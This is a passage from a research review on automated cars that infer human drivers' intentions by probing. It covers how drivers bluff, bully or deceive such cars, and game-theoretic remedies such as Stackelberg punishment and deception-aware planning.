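This version assumes that people don't react to the robot, so it can't interpret a probe. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to drivers who do react. The robot car infers both β and the driver's role, leader or follower. Its safety filter ignores driver movements to which the model gives a very low probability, which leaves the car more freedom. If the driver fits neither role, β falls, nearly every movement becomes plausible under the model, and the filter again guards against anything the driver could physically do.

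In a simulated roundabout with drivers who fitted the model, the filter overrode the planner at a rate of 4.7, compared with 23.3 for a filter that always used worst-case assumptions. With a distracted driver who held the controls constant, the rates were almost the same, at 41.7 and 42.1. There were no collisions in either case. A version that inferred the role but not β had a collision rate of 25, presumably a percentage, with the distracted driver.

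Neither method would catch the startled non-yielder, whose behaviour fits the wrong hypothesis well. Suppose the robot gives a probability w to its model being useless, in which case either type of driver slows half the time. The model also predicts that half of all drivers will slow, so seeing one slow leaves w unchanged. The robot's probability that the driver is a yielder becomes 0.8 − 0.3w. The robot waits, and so avoids the mistake, only if this stays below 0.7, which requires w to have been above one third before the drift.

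Lower confidence does discourage further probing, because the expected information gain shrinks as β falls.

### When the probe changes the driver

A patient driver may lose patience after a nudge, which Sadigh and colleagues named as a possible limit of their method. Suppose 30% of yielders who slow for a drift resent it and then refuse to yield. A slow response still raises the robot's belief to 0.8, which was correct at the time of the drift. But by the time the robot merges, the probability that the driver will yield is only 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The robot's expected penalty is 3.7 units, again worse than never probing. If more than one in eight of the yielders who slow stop yielding afterward, the drift has no value for this decision.

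Researchers commonly assume that a person's state is fixed, even when their planners probe repeatedly. Wang and colleagues, whose car maximizes the information radius, assume that drivers keep the same style throughout. Yet a driver in their simulation undergoes about five rounds of probing in 50 seconds.

To allow for change, the robot needs another step after Bayes' rule:

b″(h′) = Σₕ T(h′ | h, a) · b′(h)

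where T is the probability that the robot's action a turns hidden state h into h′. Hu and Fisac include a step like this in their belief update, but as they write it, the chance of a change does not depend on what the robot does. Their car can therefore allow for a driver who changes lane preference, but not for one who changes because of the probe.

A robot that allows for the driver changing notices change sooner but becomes certain more slowly. Suppose a driver has slowed for five drifts and then stops yielding. A robot that assumes a fixed state puts the odds that the driver is a yielder at about 1,000 to 1 after the five drifts, and its belief falls below 0.7 only after five refusals. If a second robot allows a 10% chance that each drift turns a yielder into a non-yielder, its belief levels off near 0.87, and one refusal lowers it to 0.56. But if the penalty for waiting is only 1 unit,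 merging requires a belief of 0.9, so the second robot will never merge, however often the driver slows.

### People who change their plan to suit the robot

The best evidence that a robot can change a hidden state comes from *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, by Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues. The study used the same kind of online table-carrying task as the later study of verbal communication, and kept only people who at first preferred to turn the table the way that was worse for the robot. Of those paired with a robot that pressed for the better way but gave in to people who insisted, 57% ended up turning the table the robot's way, compared with 26% of those paired with a robot that had learned by swapping roles with the person. A robot that inferred people's original preferences from their final choices would have been wrong about everyone who switched.

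In the model behind the first robot, people notice which plan the robot has been following and switch to it with probability α, which measures their adaptability. The model keeps α fixed even when a person's plan changes.

The result depends on how much history the model assumes people remember. In a pilot study with 30 people, the model assumed they considered only the previous step. Sometimes the person and the robot gave way at the same moment, each switching to the other's plan. When the person then went back to their original plan, the robot had just been following that plan, so it mistook the person's stubbornness for adaptation and stopped giving way. This happened in 23% of the samples.

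In the main experiment, with 69 people, the model used three steps of history, which described people's behaviour much better. Longer histories require more computation because, with two plans, each further step multiplies the number of possible histories by four. Even this simple task had 734 observable states, or 3,670 when combined with five possible values of α. A longer memory also makes the robot slower to respond when someone changes their behaviour.

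People's responses can also change gradually over separate encounters. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator each met an automated car 36 times. The car tried to slow them down and always assumed they would have the same best response. By the end, people online passed it more often and people in the simulator drove further in the time allowed. The simulator drivers had practised until they reached expert scores, so better driving skill probably doesn't explain the change. But participants earned points for progress, so some may have deliberately taken advantage of the car.

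Sagheb and colleagues propose a two-layer model in which the lower layer is the person's current strategy and the upper layer governs how that strategy shifts in response to the robot. Designers can solve it exactly only in small problems. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) made a version fast enough for a real car. Its upper layer is how assertive or defensive the driver thinks the car is, which changes slowly. Its lower layer is how the driver weighs progress against safety, which can change quickly. The car tracks 20 guesses about the upper layer and, for each of those, 50 about the lower layer, or 1,000 in all, but plans using only their averages. This takes about 0.11 seconds per step.

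The driver's view of the car is hard to recover because it affects driving only through the model's lower layer. A driver may speed up because the car seems timid or because they are late, and Mun and colleagues acknowledge that actions alone cannot reveal the reason. They checked their estimates for 30 real drivers against labels they had calculated using the model's own assumptions about how the layers are linked. The low errors therefore show that the method is internally consistent, but not that its estimates matched what the drivers thought.

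A car with such a model can also choose actions to influence what people learn from them. In the same study, a version designed to keep drivers unsure of its intentions received a median trust rating of 2 out of 7, compared with 5 for a version designed to be predictable.

### When the probe is also a message

A driver who sees a car drift toward the lane line is likely to ask what it means to do. The response then depends on the answer they reach:

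P(r | a, h) = Σₘ P(r | m, h) · P(m | a)

where m is the intention that the driver reads into the robot's action. Suppose a yielder slows with probability 0.9 on concluding that the car wants to merge, but with probability 0.3 on concluding that it is just wandering in its lane. The usual figure of 0.8 holds if five drivers in six read the drift as a request. If only one in three does, yielders slow just half the time. When a driver keeps speed, the robot's belief falls to 0.2, although 0.38 would be right. The robot has blamed the driver's character for its own unclear signal.

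*Pride and Prejudice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models both directions of this exchange during a lane change. It starts from Bayesian persuasion, a theory in which a sender commits to a rule linking its signals to the truth, and a receiver who knows the rule updates by Bayes' rule and acts. The sender can choose what to reveal but cannot shift the receiver's average belief. Suppose half of all cars need to change lanes. If those cars always drift and the others drift half the time, seeing a drift raises the other driver's belief that the car needs the lane to two thirds, and seeing no drift lowers it to zero. Drifts occur three quarters of the time, so the average belief is still one half. Human drivers don't commit to such a rule, but a fleet running the same software comes close to doing so.

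The model has three levels of reasoning. At the lowest, the car wanting to change lanes expects the other car to hold a constant speed. The other driver infers from the first car's movement how much it wants the lane, and responds to that. At the top level, the first car chooses its movement with this inference in mind. Li and colleagues then score a movement by four quantities:

- Self-interest covers ordinary driving aims such as speed, comfort and safety.
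- Pride is how much the movement tells the other driver about the car's wish to change lanes.
- Inquiry is the information that the other driver's response should give about how close they like to be to the car ahead. It is the expected information gain, adjusted for the traffic situation.
- Beneficence is the benefit to the other driver.

They fitted the weights on these quantities to recordings of American highway traffic. The statistics cover 40 of the 42 selected lane changes, 24 mandatory and 16 optional. In one case, a driver slowed down before changing lanes. A model without communication predicted that the driver would stay in lane and accelerate. The new model predicted that the driver would slow down, because this would draw a more revealing response from the car behind.

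| Model | Error, mandatory changes (m) | Error, optional changes (m) |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 1.715 | 1.146 |
| Full model | 1.463 | 1.068 |
| Without pride | 1.589 | 1.057 |
| Without inquiry | 1.574 | 1.123 |

On test scenes, the full model lowered the error in predicted position after three seconds by 15% for mandatory changes and 7% for optional ones. Li and colleagues conclude that inquiry matters more than pride. That holds for optional changes, but for mandatory ones, removing pride did slightly more harm on the test scenes than removing inquiry.

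The average weight on inquiry was close to zero, at −0.006 for mandatory changes and −0.026 for optional ones, though it varied a lot between drivers, so the fit doesn't show that people generally probe one another. The average weight on pride was negative, so people tended to avoid making their wishes plain. The test was also easy, because the model was predicting a driver it had already seen in the same encounter. Li and colleagues cut each encounter of about 15 seconds into 50 three-second scenes, which must overlap heavily, and used 35 for fitting and 15 for testing.

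They also tried replacing inquiry with a measure of the largest difference a response could make. This measure predicted optional changes slightly better but caused a collision in one simulated encounter, probably because it ignored how unlikely the extreme responses were.

Ten people drove in pairs in linked simulators and rated how clearly they had expressed themselves and understood the other driver. The ratings rose with the model's measures of communication, but neither correlation was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.08), and the first applied only at low levels of pride. People drove both cars, so the experiment didn't test how drivers interpret an automated car. The method is also still too slow for a car to use while driving.

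### Telling the errors apart

The robot can't tell from a single slow response whether the driver yields willingly, was startled, or is about to lose patience. Records from many drivers can separate these explanations. The table uses the figures from the examples above and assumes that drivers interpret each drift without regard to earlier ones.

| | Robot's prediction | Non-yielders startled | Yielders harden | Drift often not read as a request |
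|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who slow for a first drift | 50% | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| Of those, drivers who slow for a second drift | 68% | 71% | 54% | 41% |
| Merges beside a non-yielder after one slow response | 20% | 43% | 44% | 29% |

Designers can't tell startled drivers from hardened ones by bad merges alone, but they can with a second drift. They would need to test roughly 90 drivers who had slowed once to detect the drop from 68% to 54% reliably. They would also need to watch similar drivers without probing them, in case people lose patience in heavy traffic anyway.

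A car could test whether drivers respond to its announced intention by making the same movement with and without its turn signal. If many more drivers slow with the signal on, they are responding to the intention as well as to the car's position. A startled driver should respond more to how close and how sudden the movement is.

A high share of slow responses could also mean that most drivers are yielders. If five in six were, 70% of drivers would slow for a first drift even under the robot's original model. In that case, only 5% of merges after a slow response would be beside a non-yielder, so a fleet's records of how its merges turn out would soon show which explanation is right.

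## People who learn to take advantage of the robot

A driver who has worked out how the robot decides can mislead it deliberately. In the yielding-driver example, the robot drifts toward the lane line and merges only if the driver alongside slows. Many yielders slow to avoid a collision. Once they learn that the robot withdraws whenever they keep their speed, they can avoid both a collision and letting a car in by not slowing. Yielders and non-yielders then respond in the same way, so the robot can't tell them apart by drifting.

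A yielder who keeps speed for this reason is bluffing, because they would make room if the robot came over anyway. Bluffing is one way to exploit the robot, that is, to gain from its known caution. The table shows what happens as bluffing becomes more common, assuming that bluffers slow down as rarely as non-yielders and that waiting carries a penalty of 3 units.

| Share of yielders who bluff | Chance that a yielder slows | Probability of a yielder after slowing | Information gain (bits) | Value of the drift |
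|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| A quarter | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.275 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| All | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

When half of the yielders bluff, the drift loses three quarters of its information and nine tenths of its value. These figures assume that the robot knows how many yielders bluff. If they all bluff and the robot still uses its old model, it treats the occasional slow response as good evidence and merges when the other driver is as likely to yield as not. Drifting then raises the robot's average loss from 3 units to 3.4.

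### The crosswalk game

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) makes a similar argument about cars that always give way. It models the crosswalk as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians usually let human drivers go first, even when the pedestrian has the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or not looking. When Millard-Ball replaced the human driver in the model with a self-driving car, the pedestrian went first and won, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*.

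Suppose a pedestrian loses 1 unit by waiting and 100,000 by being hit. Stepping out makes sense only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below 1 in 100,000. An automated car can bring the chance below that limit by being sober, attentive and law-abiding, so a pedestrian who would wait for a human driver may step out in front of an automated car without any change in preferences. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball adds that pedestrians gain a reason to act unpredictably, since stepping into the street may be enough to slow the car. Automated cars could also cut in front of one another, because the other car will brake.

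Millard-Ball's car isn't trying to learn anything, but the game has the same consequence for a car that is. If everyone steps out, stepping out says nothing about who is in a hurry. Both arguments depend on three conditions:

- People can tell that the car is automated.
- They know or discover that it gives way.
- Bluffing costs them little, because the car has room to stop and never holds its ground.

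These conditions don't always hold. Volvo planned to leave the automated cars in a pilot programme unmarked. Yvkoff (2016), in *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, suggests that this would make people hesitate to cut one off. Thornton (2017), in *Study shows humans do not yet fully understand how to drive*, reports on a British simulator study which concluded that drivers did not yet know enough about automated cars to take advantage of them.

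Some people have learned to take advantage of self-driving cars. In a video covered by InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*, a driver explains that she goes first at stop signs even when it isn't her turn, because "I know that automatic car is gonna stop." One person's video doesn't show how common this behaviour is.

### Smaller gaps in front of automated cars

In *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) surveyed 998 drivers in China and South Korea. The drivers reported a greater intention to bully automated cars than human drivers. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than behavior, so several studies have measured the gaps in traffic that drivers accept.

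*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment with 18 men on a quiet Dutch road. Each sat in his own car while a Toyota Prius approached at 40 kilometres per hour. In some runs the Prius carried a fake laser sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker, but the same professional driver drove it every time. Participants lowered a hand at the last moment they would still have pulled out in front of the Prius, and their critical gap was the time it then needed to reach them.

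Critical gaps were significantly shorter when the car looked self-driving. Before the last three of these runs, the researchers told some participants that the car avoided risks and predicted other drivers accurately, and told the others that it sometimes failed to detect its surroundings. After the favourable message, the average critical gap fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds, a drop of about 14 metres at that speed. After the unfavourable message, it fell only from 6.72 to 6.54 seconds.

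Participants did not follow the self-driving car more closely than the ordinary one. They took more advantage only when the Prius was behind them or coming toward them, where its driver would have had to brake. But a hand signal carries no risk, so the study's design ensured that the third condition was met. Most of the men worked in science or technology, and some said they felt safe because a person was in the driver's seat.

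Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2024), in *In the driver's mind*, found no such effect in a simulator where a misjudgement would have meant a head-on crash. Thirty people made 3,438 decisions about whether to overtake a slow car while another approached. The oncoming car followed the same programmed movements in both sessions, but in one of them an experimenter sat at a second simulator and pretended to drive it. People were no more likely to overtake in front of the car labelled automated. The reported coefficient and its standard error imply that the label raised the odds of overtaking by at most about 12%, at 95% confidence.

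Mohammad and colleagues point out that the studies that found smaller gaps had told participants how the automated car would behave, while the studies that found no difference had not. So knowing the car's policy probably matters, as the strategic argument requires. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the gaps in the Dutch experiment were already smaller before the researchers said anything about the car's behaviour.

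Evidence from recordings of real traffic is mixed. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched 25,906 scenes recorded by Waymo cars for cut-ins, in which a driver moves into a lane just ahead of another vehicle. They compared 706 cut-ins in front of a Waymo with 3,172 in front of nearby human-driven vehicles.

| | In front of the Waymo | In front of a human driver |
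|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

Drivers typically left less room in front of the Waymo, but the smallest and most dangerous gaps were rarer there. The comparison matched scenes by traffic conditions rather than by driver, so the two groups may have contained different people. Alhuraish and colleagues also acknowledge that the Waymo keeps a longer distance from the car ahead, which may make it more common for cars moving into that space to leave a short gap behind them.

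The paper interprets the speeds as a sign of exploitation. The median driver who cut in was 6.9 kilometres per hour faster than the Waymo, compared with 3.8 when the car behind had a human driver. But a car that moves in ahead while travelling faster is pulling away, so it needs less room. The paper also reports a median smallest distance during the manoeuvre of 12.10 metres in front of the Waymo, which is larger than the median gap on entry. That is impossible if both are bumper-to-bumper distances, as the paper defines them. The median lane change lasted 0.6 seconds, barely above the detector's minimum of 0.5, so the detector may have counted movements that weren't full lane changes. The study is a reason to look for exploitation on real roads, but not strong evidence of it.

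Drivers may also differ too much for an average to be useful. In the simulator study *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, more than 90% of participants changed how they drove among automated cars, but in different ways.

### Changing only what people believe about the car

In these comparisons, a driver could have reacted to the automated car's appearance, its skill or its willingness to give way. Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020), in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, isolated willingness to give way. Eleven people used a keyboard to steer a simulated car into the next lane. Before each of four drives, the researchers told them that the car in that lane would be more aggressive than they were, less aggressive, more passive or less passive. That car ran the same passive program each time, slowing for anyone who moved ahead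 of it.

People consistently merged behind the car when they expected it to be more aggressive than they were, and ahead of it when they expected it to be less aggressive. Their beliefs about the car were enough to change their behaviour. However, each person heard each message only once, nobody could be hurt in a crash, and hearing a message just before a drive may have suggested to people what the researchers expected.

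Geary and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each side has an altruism α between 0 and 1. Someone with altruism αᵢ, facing a car with altruism αⱼ, values an outcome at

rᵢ* = [(1 − αᵢ) · rᵢ + αᵢ · (1 − αⱼ) · rⱼ] / (1 − αᵢ · αⱼ)

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the plain rewards to the person and the car. Suppose going first is worth 1 and going second is worth 0, and the driver's altruism is 0.6. If the car is entirely selfish, the driver values going first at 0.4 and letting the car go first at 0.6, so the driver gives way. If the car's altruism is 0.8, the values become 0.77 and 0.23, and the same driver goes first.

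According to the model, even drivers who slow from courtesy rather than fear may stop yielding to a car they believe is more courteous than they are. This matters for the bluffing argument, which seemed to leave these drivers out. They would be accepting what looks like an offer to go first, rather than bluffing in any hostile sense.

### Taking advantage or trusting a careful car

Alhuraish and colleagues distinguish deliberate exploitation from a subtler change, in which drivers leave less room because they correctly judge that the car will brake smoothly. Researchers could tell the two apart by comparing a car that brakes reliably and gives way with one that brakes just as reliably but takes its right of way. Drivers who merely trust the brakes should treat both cars the same. In the experiment by Soni and colleagues, the favourable message described the car as both cautious and skilled,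 so the results can't separate these explanations.

The clearest evidence of people exploiting a robot comes from an online game. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019), people met an automated car at a one-lane bridge 20 times. Whichever car started closer had the right of way. People earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took.

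In a control group of 18 people, the car backed off whenever someone drove onto the bridge out of turn. Sixteen of them took advantage of this, and all 16 did it again. Only 32% of the group described their own driving as fair, while 91% said the car's was, so most weren't simply trusting a careful driver. The game met all three conditions and paid people to hurry, so it shows that people can learn to exploit a robot but not how often they would do so on a road.

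The driver's motive makes little difference to the robot's belief. A driver who keeps speed because they trust the robot not to hit them responds the same way as a bluffer, so the robot learns less from the drift in either case. The motive does matter when designers choose a remedy, because a driver who trusts the robot to brake has done nothing wrong.

### Holding ground some of the time

A robot can make bluffing riskier by sometimes going ahead when the driver doesn't slow. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, warn that a car that always yields may make no progress in busy areas. They argue that automated cars may need to pose a credible threat of hitting people, or at least of causing them some smaller loss.

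Suppose a driver loses 2 units by slowing and 10 by having to brake hard when the robot merges anyway. Yielders then gain by bluffing unless the robot merges anyway at least one time in five. Even if this makes every yielder respond honestly, half of all drivers still keep speed, and four fifths of those are non-yielders. Merging beside drivers who keep speed has an expected penalty of 8 units, compared with 3 for waiting. Merging in a fifth of these cases, or a tenth of all encounters, adds an expected loss of 5 units each time. That averages 0.5 units per encounter, which cancels the entire benefit of the drift. Most of the drivers forced to brake would be non-yielders who had responded honestly.

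In an earlier part of the study by Geary and colleagues, participants drove as if in a rush against a car programmed to speed up and block them, and the two cars crashed. A safety filter would prevent this by making the robot car back off in time, but drivers who know about the filter could then ignore the car's attempts to block them.

Cities could instead change the conditions around the car. Yvkoff mentions barriers between cars and pedestrians, stricter enforcement against jaywalking, and laws that free automated cars from liability when someone else breaks the rules. The liability laws would make stepping into the road riskier only if manufacturers then made their cars less cautious.

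### Punishing drivers who push in

Cooper and colleagues looked for a punishment that would deter people at the lowest cost to the car. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a policy and the other makes its best reply. Let π_A be the car's policy, M(π_A) the person's best reply to it, and V_A and V_B the resulting rewards to the car and the person. A Stackelberg punishment is the policy that solves

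max V_A(π_A, M(π_A)) subject to V_B(π_A, M(π_A)) ≤ θ

so the car does as well as it can while holding the person's reward to a cap θ. Without the cap, the car's best policy in the bridge game would be to take the bridge first every time. With no concern for its own reward, the harshest punishment would be to block the bridge indefinitely.

The researchers set the cap at 2 cents. After someone pushed in, the car drove onto the bridge first in the next round and blocked it for about 18 seconds. If the person then respected the right of way, the car went back to cooperating. In the simplified game used to compute the policy, the person earned about 12 cents by going first and 10 by going second. Someone who pushed in therefore gained about 2 cents and lost at least 8 in the following round.

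Of the 37 people who met this car, 31 pushed in at least once. Fourteen of them never did it again, whereas all 16 people in the control group who pushed in did it again (p = 0.0016). Most of the other 17 stopped after a few rounds. One wrote that "anything I gained by doing that was quickly lost in the next round". The car also honked when someone pushed in and throughout the punishment, so the horn may explain part of the effect.

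People accepted the punishment surprisingly well. Among those who met the punishing car, 85% described its driving as fair, a share not significantly different from the control group's, and 73% described their own driving as fair. But they could see why they were being punished, because the penalty came immediately after they took the bridge when the car had the right of way.

A robot that punished drivers for not slowing would instead be acting on an inference that they were bluffing. In the earlier example where half of the yielders bluff, 65% of drivers keep speed when the robot drifts, but only 31% of those are bluffing. The other 69%, who never meant to yield or are honest yielders who happened not to slow, would also be punished. Even a bluffer would have broken no rule, because a driver already in the lane normally has priority over a car moving into it.

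Some drivers don't slow down because they haven't seen the robot. Blocking their path is dangerous, and they can't learn from a penalty they don't connect with their own driving. A car that crawls for 18 seconds also delays everyone behind it. And since drivers rarely meet the same car twice in a row, the whole fleet would have to keep track of individual drivers. Cooper and colleagues leave open how a punishment policy would work alongside a real car's built-in safety features.

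A car that promptly takes its own turn, as Waymo's more assertive cars now do, can reduce the reward for pushing in without punishing anyone. The car doesn't need to work out whether the other driver is bluffing, because it acts on a visible right of way.

### Planning for people who hide their intent

Most methods for inferring a person's goal assume that the person heads for it efficiently. *Deceptive Path Planning* (2025) models the moving person and the watching robot as opponents in a game where each acts on its own beliefs and the person doesn't know how the robot infers the goal. Physical limits restrict how many misleading steps the person can take and still reach the goal.

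*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses such limits to design probes that still work on someone trying to mislead the robot. In its simulation, a car meets a person in the road who is either on foot or riding a Segway. Riders can move much faster in one direction. The car's planner uses a form of dual control that assumes the person will try to keep the car uncertain for as long as that helps them cause a collision.

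In one run, the person switched between walking and riding movements for more than four seconds to hide whether they were on foot or riding. The car then turned left, which forced them to either stop threatening it or move in a way that revealed they were on foot. They made the revealing movement, and the car turned right and passed in front of them. A harmless drift would not have forced this choice, because a deceiver can ignore it without losing their position.

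The team compared the planner with three others in 1,000 simulated runs for each kind of person. The figures are the shares of runs that ended in a collision or with the car off the road.

| Simulated person | Trusts its best guess | Ignores unlikely types | Guards against every type | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, within the planner's assumption | 40.7% | 31.2% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
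| Deceptive, breaking the assumption | 62.5% | 51.3% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| Noisily rational | 10.3% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

The planner assumes that people never act in a way that only a type it considers improbable would. When the deceiver broke this assumption, the failure rate rose more than sixfold. A planner that guarded against every type was much safer with the deceiver, but with each kind of person it left the task unfinished in more than half of the runs. Preparing for deception did no harm with the noisily rational person, who wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

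Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, examined the causes of such failures in 20,000 more simulated runs against a deceptive person. The car's inference failed in 475 runs, and 338 of those (71%) ended unsafely, compared with about 0.5% of the other runs. Hu then trained a classifier to predict from the starting situation whether the inference would fail. Excluding the situations it flagged, about 5% of the total, reduced the unsafe runs from 438 to 107 in 20,000.

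The resulting safety guarantee covers only the simulated opponent used in the test, and real people may find other ways to mislead the car. The car also needs something safe to do in the situations it rejects. Hu suggests a more cautious backup filter or, in assisted driving, handing control back to the human driver.
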